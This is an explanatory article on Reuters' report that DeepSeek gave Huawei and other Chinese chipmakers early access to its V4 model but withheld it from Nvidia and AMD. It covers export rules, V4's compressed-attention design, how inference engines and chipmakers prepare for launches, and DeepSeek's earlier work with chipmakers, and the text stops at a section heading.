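# DeepSeek's withholding of its V4 model from Nvidia and AMD before release

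## What Reuters reported, and the companies and terms involved

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company whose models anyone may download and run. In February 2026, the news agency Reuters reported that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers early access to V4, its upcoming flagship language model, but not the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Early access means receiving a model's weights, code or design details before the public release, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Chipmakers use the time to write and tune the software that runs the model on their processors. DeepSeek released V4 publicly on 24 April 2026.

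### The report of 25 February 2026

Krystal Hu, Stephen Nellis and Fanny Potkin wrote the original article, Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026). They relied on two people "familiar with the matter" and did not indicate whether these people worked for DeepSeek, a chipmaker or another organisation. According to the sources, DeepSeek had not shown V4 to Nvidia or AMD but had given Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei, a head start of several weeks to optimise their software. Reuters called this a break with standard industry practice and said DeepSeek had previously worked closely with Nvidia's technical staff.

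Nvidia and AMD declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Huawei did not respond. Reuters could not immediately determine why DeepSeek withheld the model. Ben Bajarin of the research firm Creative Strategies, the only outside analyst in the article, expected little effect on Nvidia and AMD.

The sources had expected the release around the Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February, so V4 was already late when the article appeared. DeepSeek released it 58 days after the article. If Nvidia and AMD had no access before then, the Chinese firms had a lead of more than eight weeks.

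### Who named Cambricon

Huawei is the only Chinese chipmaker mentioned in the original Reuters report and in the copy printed by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Many later accounts also mention Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer.

The Financial Times appears to have been the first to name Cambricon, in a report that taibo.cn's *It is reported that DeepSeek will release a V4 multimodal model* (2026) dates to 28 February. Its sources said DeepSeek had worked with Huawei and Cambricon to optimise V4 for their latest hardware, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans V4 multimodal model release this week, sources say* (2026). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 tests China’s AI ambitions against US rivals* gives the same account. None of the three companies immediately responded. Joint optimisation implies access of some kind, but neither summary says when the work began or mentions Nvidia and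 AMD. The sources were wrong to expect V4 within a week and to describe it as a model that would generate images and video. DeepSeek released two language models almost eight weeks later, and its release list (DeepSeek, 2026) shows an experimental vision version only in August.

Better evidence came on 3 April from The Information, an American technology news site. Two people close to DeepSeek told the site that the company had spent the previous few months working with Huawei and Cambricon to rewrite parts of the model's underlying code and test it, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026). The Information also reported that Chinese chip companies had received early access and Nvidia had not, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek v4 will reportedly run entirely on Huawei chips*. The Information is therefore a second outlet for the central claim, though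 perhaps not an independent one, since it and Reuters may have spoken to the same people. The Decoder mentioned only Nvidia, so the exclusion of AMD seems to rest on the two Reuters sources alone.

Secondary coverage soon combined these reports. Tech Jacks Solutions' *DeepSeek V4 Expected This Week as China's Flagship AI Model Returns* credited Reuters with reporting that DeepSeek had shared V4 with Huawei and Cambricon, but Reuters had not reported this. On launch day, The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* (2026) placed the Cambricon claim directly before the exclusion of Nvidia and AMD, which made the two read as one story.

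### Later statements by the companies

DeepSeek, Nvidia and AMD appear never to have publicly confirmed, denied or corrected the report. DeepSeek ended its launch announcement (DeepSeek, 2026) with a reminder to trust only its official accounts, but the reminder did not mention chipmakers. Reuters stood by its report, which Baptista repeated unchanged in its launch coverage. Another Reuters article that week, *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* (Baptista, Wang and Pan, 2026), contrasted DeepSeek's past reliance on Nvidia with its close collaboration with Huawei.

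The Huawei part of the story is well established. Chow and Chen reported in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that, hours after the release, Huawei announced in a livestream that its newest Ascend chips had "day zero" adaptation to V4. DeepSeek's engineers write in the model's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that they tested one of their speed-up methods on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend processors. On 30 September, DeepSeek published Ascend versions of much of its low-level software. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, treat these versions as the product of a trade between Huawei, which has hardware, and DeepSeek, which has models. Two people later told The Information, for its article *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*, that DeepSeek was helping to design future Huawei chips.

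None of this bears on whether DeepSeek withheld V4 from Nvidia and AMD before release. Launch-day support is also a poor guide. weijinresearch's *DeepSeek-V4* credits both Huawei and Cambricon with launch-day support, but Nvidia also offered the larger V4 model on its own hosted service from launch day (23 April in US time), according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026).

### The companies and the export rules

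DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund (Gordon, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*). It began in 2023 as a side project of the fund, which had a stock of powerful Nvidia processors, according to Daily Sabah's *Industry awaits DeepSeek's new model seen as test of China's AI*. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, and R1, released in January 2025, performed close to the best American models at a low reported training cost and set off a sharp fall in US technology shares.

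Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the graphics processors (GPUs) that most companies use to train AI models. AMD is its main American rival in these chips. Huawei, a telecommunications and electronics group based in Shenzhen, designs the Ascend AI processors, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them. Cambricon, based in Beijing, is a much smaller company that specialises in AI chips.

US law limited which chips DeepSeek could buy. In October 2022 the government barred sales to China of chips above set thresholds of total processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. To comply, Nvidia built the H800, a weakened version of its H100, as Gregory Allen told a committee of the US House of Representatives. The government later tightened the limits, but in 2025 it let Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, both chips for running finished models, back into China.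 AMD sold $390 million worth of the MI308 in one quarter. In January 2026 the government also began allowing sales of some stronger chips case by case, with a 25 percent charge on the sales, according to *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*.

Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, remained restricted, but a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on it. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* later found support for the allegation in the published weights. Reuters could not establish whether DeepSeek had approval to buy even the H20 or the MI308. In 2025, the Chinese government ordered a security review of the H20 and asked AI companies to buy foreign chips only when necessary.

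### The V4 models and their dates

DeepSeek delayed V4's release repeatedly. On 9 January The Information reported that the model would come "in the coming weeks". In April DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told staff to expect it late that month, according to a Chinese report summarised in CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release*. DeepSeek released it in late April as planned.

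| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 February | Reuters reports that Nvidia and AMD have had no access to V4 |
| 28 February | The Financial Times names Cambricon alongside Huawei |
| 3 April | The Information reports months of joint work with Huawei and Cambricon |
| 24 April | DeepSeek releases previews of V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion active) and V4-Flash (284 billion, 13 billion active) |
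| 13 August | DeepSeek releases the final version of V4-Pro |
| 10 September | DeepSeek releases V4.1-Flash (552 billion parameters) and retires V4-Flash |
| 17 October | DeepSeek updates V4.1-Flash |

Alongside V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro because the newer, smaller model did better in tests of performance, cost and speed. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reported in *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) that a larger V4.1-Pro was in limited testing in early November.

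### From question to answer: the technical terms

When someone asks a chatbot that runs on V4-Pro a question, the software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A million tokens come to about 750,000 English words. The answer then depends on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are 1.6 trillion numbers that DeepSeek set during **training**, when it ran 33 trillion tokens of data through the model and adjusted the weights step by step. Running the finished model to produce answers is called **inference**, and it doesn't change the weights. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers have had success with inference but struggle with the far more complex work of training, so a model that "runs on Huawei chips" need not have been trained on them. V4 has **open weights**,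 which means anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines.

V4-Pro is a **mixture of experts**. Most of its parameters are divided among many separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Of the 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion, or about 3 percent, are active for any one token. This saves a great deal of arithmetic but no memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them must stay loaded.

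How much memory the weights take depends on the **number format**. In FP8 each weight takes one byte, so 1.6 trillion weights would fill about 1,600 gigabytes. FP4 would halve that to about 800. DeepSeek stores the experts in FP4 and some other parts at higher precision, and Willison (2026) notes in *DeepSeek V4* that the download is 865 gigabytes. No single chip holds that much, so operators spread the model over several. At launch, FP4 saved memory but didn't make the arithmetic faster. DeepSeek's engineers write that existing hardware had the same peak speed when multiplying FP4 by FP8 numbers as when multiplying two FP8 numbers.

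The chips process the whole question at once (prefill), then produce the answer one token at a time (decoding). Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, including those already written in the answer, so the system keeps a record of them, the **KV cache**, and reads it back at each step instead of recomputing everything. The cache is tiny for a short question, but if the user attaches a large archive of documents, the cache can take up much of a chip's fast memory and limit how many people the chip can serve. V4's design compresses the cache heavily. At a length of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10 percent as much cache as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 27 percent as much computation per token. V4.1-Flash reduced the cache further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, or about 0.9 gigabytes for a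 million tokens, roughly a quarter of what V4-Flash needed.

Each operation in this process needs a **kernel**, a small program that carries it out on a particular kind of chip. V4's design would have broken down into hundreds of small operations, but DeepSeek replaced most of them with fused kernels that do several jobs in one go. One of these kernels handles communication between experts. When experts sit on different chips, tokens have to be sent to the right chip and the results sent back. The kernel lets the chips compute on one group of experts while data for the next group is still in transit. In DeepSeek's tests on Nvidia and Huawei processors, this software change made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without fusion, and up to 1.96 times as fast where quick responses mattered most.

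Kernels are part of the **software stack** that a chip needs, along with compilers and libraries. Nvidia's stack is CUDA, AMD's is ROCm, and Huawei's for its Ascend chips is CANN. Engineers generally have to adapt and retune a kernel before it runs well on another company's stack. An **inference engine**, such as vLLM, SGLang or Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, is a program that runs on top of the stack. It groups many users' questions into batches and divides the chips' time and memory among them. A chip has **Day-0 support** for a model if software that runs the model on that chip exists on the day the model is released.

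Engineers describe that speed with two measures. **Throughput** is the number of tokens a chip produces per second for all users together, and **interactivity** is the number per second that one user sees. Raising one usually lowers the other. For example, a hypothetical chip that serves 10 people at 100 tokens per second each has a throughput of 1,000 tokens per second, and a 300-token answer takes three seconds. With 100 people on the same chip, each might get 30 tokens per second. Throughput triples to 3,000, which makes each token cheaper for the operator, but the person asking about the leaves waits ten seconds.

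## How chipmakers normally prepare for a new model

Giving chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD early access to a major new model is standard practice, according to Reuters. Chipmakers, engine teams and hosting companies have described how they prepare in their launch posts.

### What the developer shares, and on what terms

Engineers can start writing kernels from a description of the model's design alone, because it specifies the size and order of every operation. They need the developer's reference code, a simple but usually slow implementation, to know what a correct output looks like. They need the weights to test the whole model.

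A cautious developer can first send dummy weights, which are random numbers in the same shapes as the real weights. Engineers can use them to measure memory use and the speed of most kernels, but not to check whether the model's answers are right, and dummy weights send tokens to the experts in unrealistic patterns. Engineers also need the real weights to prepare a speculator, a small model that guesses the next few tokens so that the large model can check them all at once. Philip Kiely of the hosting company Baseten says in the Latent Space podcast episode *The Inference Engineering Masterclass* that his team trains speculators on internal data from runs of the full model.

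Chipmakers are only one of the groups that receive models before release. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it worked with inference engines such as vLLM and llama.cpp and with cloud hosts such as Azure, AWS and Cloudflare. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) names 14 such platforms, along with four chip companies: Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Groq.

The vLLM engine team has published its terms for such work in its *Collaboration Policy*. The team opens a private chat channel and a private copy of its code for each developer, who can invite others to both. It also talks to chipmakers and hosting companies, with permission. Its maintainers promise to keep the model's design and release date confidential, store the weights on secure servers and delete them on request. They will go through a developer's security review but have no formal certification. A developer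 may exclude particular maintainers, though vLLM advises against it because losing their expertise could delay the release. Under these terms, a developer could work with vLLM and still leave out a chipmaker.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used a stricter arrangement for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that it released in July 2026. A few companies tested the model on their own systems before the release, and both Moonshot and the vLLM team had to approve each one. vLLM (2026) explains that this gave the engineers feedback from real use without spreading the unreleased files widely.

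Developers and chipmakers rarely disclose how long before release the work begins. Jeffrey Morgan, who runs Ollama, a platform for running open models, said his team gets a model "a few weeks in advance" if it is lucky, according to MindStudio's *How Ollama Pulls Off Day-Zero Launches for New Open Models*. He said most of the integration work happens in the last 24 hours and called it "a fire drill". This is weak evidence, because it comes from a software vendor's summary of an interview and Ollama isn't a chipmaker. If Morgan's experience is typical, the several weeks that Huawei and other Chinese firms reportedly had with V4 were a good lead but not unusual.

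Nvidia also uses the phrase "early access" to mean customers' early access to its own software. NVIDIA's *Model Early Access Builds* lists experimental software packages, each for one model, that customers can download before Nvidia's next stable software release. Nvidia writes that it prepares each package before the model launches, but the dates don't always fit. It released the package for Kimi K2.6 on 4 June 2026, although Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had already compared V4 with K2.6 on 24 April in its launch-day article, also titled *DeepSeek-V4*. The existence of such a package therefore isn't evidence that Nvidia had the model before the public did.

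### From the first token to a tested recipe

Engineers first try to get the model to produce any text. Kiely considers this step usually fairly easy, because the maintainers of the open-source engines often receive the weights early or the developer's engineers add the necessary code. Moonshot, for example, wrote the first version of the Kimi K3 code for vLLM. Getting a service ready for customers takes far more work, according to Kiely.

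The next task is to check the outputs. When Alibaba released Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, in August 2026, AMD (2026) published its own test results the same day. The FP8 version, running on AMD chips through vLLM, correctly answered 95.9 percent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A smaller FP4 version scored about 95.6 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. These scores show that nothing had gone badly wrong, but the problems are short and easy for a model of this size, so they would not reveal faults that appear only in long documents.

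Some faults are very hard to find. Ali Taha, Kiely's colleague at Baseten, described models that repeated a single token over and over on one inference engine but worked normally on another with the same weights. In other cases, a model failed on one cluster of machines but not on another, because a kernel had a timing error that appeared only where the connections between machines were slower. Such errors can go unnoticed through days of testing until thousands of people start using the model.

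Once the outputs are right, engineers replace slow general-purpose code with dedicated kernels. A chipmaker's own staff matter most at this step because they know the hardware best. For gpt-oss, Nvidia wrote the kernel that runs the experts on its Blackwell chips, and OpenAI's engineers wrote a different one for Nvidia's older Hopper generation, according to vLLM (2025). To support AMD chips, the vLLM team extended a kernel it had written in Triton, a programming language that works on several makes of chip. Kimi K3's experts use an unusual mathematical function that vLLM's fast FP4 code didn't support, so the model would have fallen back on slower code if engineers hadn't added support for the function.

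The kernels must also fit the model's number format. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so MXFP4, the FP4 variant OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, adds a shared scaling factor for every 32 numbers. Blackwell chips can calculate in this format directly. On chips that can't, the kernel must first unpack each number into a longer format. Engineers sometimes convert the model to suit their hardware. For Qwen 3.8, AMD converted the experts to MXFP4. The developers of SGLang made a version in NVFP4, Nvidia's own four-bit format, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Qwen3.8* (2026). Both groups had these versions ready on release day.

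A smaller format also reduces the number of chips a model needs. In FP8, the weights of Qwen 3.8 fill about 2,400 gigabytes, and AMD spread them over 16 chips in two servers. The MXFP4 version fits on eight newer chips in one server. For the two-server setup, AMD advises users to give each server half of the layers and to split each layer among that server's eight chips. If they split every layer across both servers, the chips would have to exchange results over the slow link between the servers at every layer.

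The best way to divide a model among chips can differ between reading the prompt and writing the answer. The SGLang team found that Nvidia chips read long Qwen prompts 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast when each chip held a few complete layers as when each held a share of the experts. The team preferred to divide the experts for writing the answer, so it put the two phases on separate groups of chips and wrote software to pass the KV cache from one group to the other.

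On release day, the engineers publish a recipe, a ready-made software package with the exact commands and settings for running the model. These recipes are often incomplete. AMD's FP8 recipe for running Qwen 3.8 on vLLM limited each request to 32,768 tokens, although AMD described the model as designed for long texts. The recipe also turned off prefix caching, which lets the engine reuse stored work when two requests begin with the same text. For Kimi K3, the vLLM project planned to offer validated recipes for Nvidia chips but only an initial version for AMD chips, with more tuning to follow.

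Tuning after release can matter more than the work before it. MiniMax M3, another large Chinese model, was supported on AMD's MI355X chips on release day. According to vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026), engineers from AMD and the company Embedded LLM later raised its throughput from 109 tokens per second per chip at release to 342 in a test with 32 simultaneous requests.

### Why V4 needed new software

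The amount of work depends mostly on how much of the design is new. Kiely's example of an easy launch is Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot made by training K2.5 further. Its structure stayed much the same, so most of the existing software still worked. Baseten only had to redo the conversion to FP4, train a new speculator and test the result. Kiely thinks DeepSeek's models tend to be the hardest, because DeepSeek introduces the most new structures from one model to the next.

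V4's largest change is in attention, which lets a model use earlier tokens when it produces a new one. In many models, each layer stores an entry in its KV cache for every token. V4 stores fewer entries by merging neighbouring tokens in two ways.

In 30 of V4-Pro's 61 layers, the ratio is 4 to 1. Each entry is a weighted sum of eight tokens, and a new entry begins every four tokens, so neighbouring entries overlap. A million-token text leaves about 250,000 entries, too many to read for every new token. A small component called the indexer scores them all, and the model reads only the highest-scoring ones (512 by default, according to vLLM), which gives it detail from selected passages. In the other 31 layers, the ratio is 128 to 1 and the entries don't overlap. A million tokens then leave only about 8,000 entries, so the model can read them all and get a rough view of the whole text.

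Compression alone would leave some recent text unavailable. In a layer with a ratio of 128 to 1, the first compressed entry isn't complete until the 128th token, so the 50th token would have no entry to attend to. V4 therefore also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed in a sliding window.

V4 also saves memory by storing one vector per entry instead of the two in standard attention, a key for finding relevant tokens and a value that holds their content. Models commonly mark a token's position by rotating its key. Because V4's single vector also serves as the value, the rotation carries over into the output, and reversing it takes an extra operation that standard attention kernels don't include.

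The savings are large. vLLM estimated the cache for one text of 1,048,576 tokens, with every number stored in 16 bits, and compared V4 with a model of the same depth built like DeepSeek's earlier V3.2. The arithmetic works out as follows:

| Type of layer | Entries per layer | Bytes per entry | Cache per layer | Layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 1,048,576 | 1,408 | 1.375 GiB | 61 | 83.9 GiB |
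| V4, 4 to 1 | 262,144 | 1,280 | 320 MiB | 30 | 9.38 GiB |
| V4, 128 to 1 | 8,192 | 1,024 | 8 MiB | 31 | 0.24 GiB |

V4's total is 9.62 GiB (a GiB is about 7 percent larger than a gigabyte), about 8.7 times smaller than the older design's. The 4-to-1 layers account for almost all of V4's total. In practice, vLLM stores the entries in FP8 and the indexer's data in FP4, which roughly halves the total.

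Suppose a server has 500 gigabytes of memory left after loading a model's weights. With 16-bit caches, it could hold five texts of a million tokens under the old design and 48 under the new one. A company that rents out the server could spread its cost over many more customers, provided the inference engine can handle the new kind of cache.

Many engines couldn't handle V4's cache without changes. An engine allocates cache memory in blocks of a fixed number of tokens, and many are designed for models whose layers all store their cache in the same way. V4 has some layers that store one entry for every four tokens, others that store one for every 128, and also a sliding window. If each type had its own block size, the engine would have to track them separately and would leave gaps of unused memory. The vLLM team solved this by making every block represent 256 tokens of the original text, so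 the engine can use the same unit for every layer. A block holds 64 entries in a 4-to-1 layer and two in a 128-to-1 layer.

The engine also has to handle unfinished entries. If a user's text stops at token 200, a 128-to-1 layer has completed one entry and has 72 tokens left over. The engine has to keep these tokens until the next entry is complete, and move them with the cache if another chip takes over the request. vLLM stores them as if they were a second sliding window so that it can reuse existing software.

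An engine that stores the cache badly can lose the whole advantage, as the cloud host Together AI found when it first ran V4 on a server with Nvidia's B200 chips. For prefix caching, its engine saved the sliding window for the full length of the text, so V4 needed about 3.8 kilobytes of cache per token, more than the 3.4 kilobytes its software for DeepSeek's V3 needed. Together AI's *Serving DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company then kept only the windows it was most likely to need again, which raised the server's capacity from about 1.2 million to 3.7 million tokens. The company seems not to have adopted this everywhere, since it also writes that its current setup still stored the full windows. Another option is to save no windows and recompute them when needed, which takes up to about 8,000 tokens of extra work per request.

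V4's new operations also needed new kernels. In many of these operations, the chip spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, so vLLM's engineers fused several of them. One fused kernel prepares the queries and the uncompressed entries before attention and ran 10 to 20 times as fast as the simple version. Another combines the reversed rotation with the conversion to FP8 and ran two to three times as fast. These speedups are for individual operations, not the whole model. The engineers also ran independent operations at the same time, which cut total response time by 5 to 6 percent when few people were using the system.

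Two other changes received less attention. In an ordinary model, residual connections add each layer's result to a running total that passes from layer to layer. V4 instead uses manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), which carry several totals side by side and mix them at each layer. The vLLM team counted mHC among the easier changes to adapt. V4's experts come in MXFP4, a format that needs special handling in the engine. Engineers already had some experience with it because gpt-oss had used it eight months earlier. They could also reuse several fused kernels from V3.2.

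Engineers who first saw V4 on release day would have had some of the parts, but not the compressed attention or the memory management that goes with it. Together AI expected the delay to affect users unequally, with long conversations benefiting early from the smaller cache and short chats depending more on new kernels that were not yet fast.

### What other launches disclose

The launches of other models support Reuters' description of the custom, though companies reveal little about when chipmakers got access. For gpt-oss, OpenAI said it had partnered with hosting and software platforms "ahead of launch". It also mentioned working with Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Groq on performance, but didn't say when. Nvidia wrote that its engineers "partnered closely with OpenAI" to make the models fast on the first day. AMD had instructions ready for running and fine-tuning them in its *Day 0 Developer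 Guide*. Earlier access is almost certain, because dedicated Nvidia kernels came out with gpt-oss.

For Qwen 3.8, AMD thanked Alibaba's Qwen team but did not say when it received the model. The SGLang developers named Nvidia, AMD and Alibaba as collaborators, also without giving a date. AMD had tested and converted the 2.4-trillion-parameter model by release day, so it very probably had the weights beforehand. It may not have had them for long, since its announcement still listed "benchmark placeholders" among its main points, which suggests that AMD published it in a hurry.

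Kimi K3 is the best-documented case. vLLM described the preparations five days before the release, while they were still underway. Moonshot had shared details of the design, Nvidia had written kernels for two of the model's new components, and AMD had a first version of its own running, but vLLM didn't say when Nvidia and AMD had first seen the model.

American developers also follow this custom. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes how the SGLang team worked with Meta in August 2026 to support Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

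| Launch | Companies and projects involved | What is public about early access |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras, Groq, 14 platforms | OpenAI worked with the platforms before launch |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Nvidia, AMD, vLLM, approved test partners | vLLM describes shared design details and tests before release |
| Qwen 3.8, August 2026 | Nvidia, AMD, SGLang | AMD and LMSYS name collaborators but give no starting date |
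| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | SGLang | LMSYS describes a partnership with Meta |

It is hard to measure how common this custom is. SGLang's *Day-0 Model Support* lists models from Baidu, Ant Group, Z.ai and DeepSeek among its additions in the second half of 2026. But first-day support doesn't prove early access, because engineers can sometimes adapt a model with a familiar design within hours. The evidence is also one-sided, because partners write about launches they took part in, while a chipmaker that a developer leaves out has little reason to announce it. Kiely is probably about right that engine teams "oftentimes" receive weights ahead of time.

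The custom also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. For Kimi K3, Nvidia's kernels were in final tuning when AMD's version was still in early testing, although both companies were working with vLLM.

### Benefits, risks and leaks

A developer gains users if its model runs well everywhere on the first day. According to Morgan, demand for a model usually peaks on that day, and a slow model can put people off as much as an inaccurate one. Poor hosting can also hurt the developer's reputation. Taha pointed out that someone who gets bad answers from Kimi through a cloud service will blame Kimi, not the cloud company. Moonshot has responded by publishing a test of how faithfully each host runs its models.

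Early access lets chipmakers' customers run a popular new model on their chips as soon as it is released. Chipmakers also learn where model design is heading, which is useful because they plan their chips years in advance. But a developer may postpone the release or change the model at the last minute, and the chipmakers' engineers then have to repeat some of their tests.

The main risk for the developer is that someone with the weights could leak them before it has finished its safety tests or prepared its own service. Once the file has spread, the leak can't be undone. Less serious leaks also happen. In one of OpenAI's published demonstrations of gpt-oss, a user tells the model that details about it have leaked online in the past few days and asks how many experts it has in each layer. The model searches the web, finds an article and correctly answers 128. OpenAI doesn't explain how the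 information got out, and there is no evidence that a chipmaker was responsible.

An open-weight model's design becomes public on release day, so giving chipmakers early access can reveal it only weeks sooner. Those weeks may still matter to a developer whose rivals copy good ideas quickly. For example, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, uses the sparse attention that DeepSeek introduced.

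To give engineers more time without a long period of secrecy, Moonshot followed vLLM's suggestion to announce Kimi K3 first and promise the weights by 27 July. The engineers could then finish their work on a final model, and the public knew when to expect it. Moonshot kept to the date (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). DeepSeek had announced V4 and published its weights together on 24 April, so any chipmaker without early access had to start from scratch that day.

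## How DeepSeek had worked with chipmakers before V4

Reuters reported that DeepSeek broke with standard industry practice by withholding V4 from Nvidia and AMD. Whether it also broke with its own practice depends on how it handled four earlier launches: V3 in December 2024, R1 in January 2025, V3.1 in August 2025 and the experimental V3.2-Exp in September 2025. The V3 and V3.2-Exp launches are the most informative because the companies involved described some of the preparation.

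### V3 and the first-day support for AMD

In an early version of the instructions released with the weights of its V3 model, DeepSeek wrote that it had "partnered with open-source communities and hardware vendors" to offer several ways of running the model. It listed software for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips.

AMD is the only chipmaker that DeepSeek named as a collaborator. DeepSeek said it had worked with "the AMD team" to support V3 on AMD's chips from the first day through the SGLang engine, in both FP8 and BF16, a 16-bit format. AMD (2025) also credited "close collaboration with the DeepSeek team" and wrote that its chips and software had played a part in key stages of V3's development. That last claim may be unreliable, because the same post wrongly describes V3 as a model for both text and images. But both companies say they worked together, and AMD almost certainly had some form of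 early access to V3. Neither discloses whether this included the weights.

Nvidia's chips also had working software on the first day. According to SGLang's *DeepSeek V3.1/V3/R1 Support*, the SGLang and DeepSeek teams worked together to run the FP8 version on both Nvidia and AMD chips. Nvidia's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, had a separate code branch for V3, which suggests that someone had started early, but it couldn't yet run the model in FP8. DeepSeek had published the weights only in FP8, so TensorRT-LLM users who wanted BF16 had to convert them, which increased their size from 670 gigabytes to about 1,340.

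Huawei's inference engine for Ascend chips, MindIE, could run V3 in BF16 but apparently not in FP8. DeepSeek linked to Huawei's instructions and did not mention any joint work. So DeepSeek was already directing users to Ascend chips more than a year before the Reuters report, though AMD's chips had better support.

### What Nvidia's technical staff did

Reuters gave no details of DeepSeek's earlier work with Nvidia's technical staff, but it may have had in mind a letter it had covered four weeks before. On 28 January, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the US House Select Committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia.

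In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek train V3 much more efficiently on the weakened H800 chips. As evidence, he quoted two passages from Nvidia's records. One credits an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", and the other gives V3's training time as 2.788 million chip-hours.

Both passages appear word for word in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), where DeepSeek's engineers describe their own work. Nvidia's staff probably copied them from the public report, so the quotations don't show what Nvidia contributed. In the letter, Moolenaar quoted no passage that describes specific technical help, though the committee may have seen such passages.

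*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes some of this co-design. Within a server, H800 chips exchange data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the unrestricted version. During training, DeepSeek therefore avoided splitting individual layers across chips and arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit. The full training run took about 57 days on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia's engineers may have advised on any of these choices, but the design addresses a speed limit that DeepSeek could have measured itself.

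Moolenaar also wrote that Nvidia had proposed offering DeepSeek's model as a NIM, a ready-made software package for Nvidia's business customers. Nvidia also used R1 to write attention kernels automatically, according to another document. These examples show that Nvidia wanted to use and distribute DeepSeek's models, but not that it received any of them before release.

According to Reuters' article on the letter, published in The Standard as *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, the documents cover Nvidia's activities in 2024. Moolenaar accepted that nothing public linked DeepSeek to the Chinese military at the time, and that Nvidia had treated it as a commercial partner "deserving of standard technical support", which fits the help chipmakers ordinarily give large customers. He had a reason to emphasise the help, because he was arguing for strict enforcement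 of the rules on selling Nvidia's newer H200 chips to China.

Nvidia replied that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military and that it would make no sense for the military to depend on American technology. 3DTested pointed out that this did not address the claim about technical assistance. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. Nvidia's engineers therefore probably supported DeepSeek in 2024, but the public evidence doesn't establish how much they helped or whether they saw V3 early.

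### R1 and the failed training on Ascend

R1 is a poor test of whether chipmakers had early access because it has the same architecture as V3, so engineers could run it with software they had already written. SGLang lists first-day support for both models on Nvidia and AMD chips. Huawei's Ascend developer community made R1 and V3 available on 4 February 2025, about two weeks after R1's release, according to Huawei Cloud Developer Alliance's *Deploy DeepSeek‑V3 on Ascend*.

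DeepSeek ran its own service for both models on Nvidia H800s. Engineers preparing to run the models on a large Huawei system that summer used this service as a reference, so their work still followed a design that DeepSeek had tuned for Nvidia. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used groups of 32 H800s to read prompts, at about 4,000 tokens per second per chip, not counting text already in the cache. When writing answers, each chip produced about 1,850 tokens per second.

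Before V4, DeepSeek reportedly tried to train another model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend after R1's success, but that persistent technical problems had interrupted the training. DeepSeek then used Nvidia chips for training and Huawei's for inference, according to three sources cited in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025).

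Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. The difficulties included unstable chips, slow connections between them and weaker software, according to *Difficulties training the start-up's latest model with Huawei's Ascend chips*, a summary on the semiconductor forum SemiWiki. Training is especially sensitive to these faults because many chips must work together for weeks. The problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed a planned launch in May.

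All of these accounts come from one Financial Times article, so they don't confirm each other. If the article was right, Huawei's engineers were working on an unreleased DeepSeek model in DeepSeek's office by the summer of 2025. That is closer cooperation than the several weeks of early access that Reuters later reported for V4. The cooperation continued after the failed training, with the two companies still adapting the model for inference on Ascend.

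### V3.1 and the number format for Chinese chips

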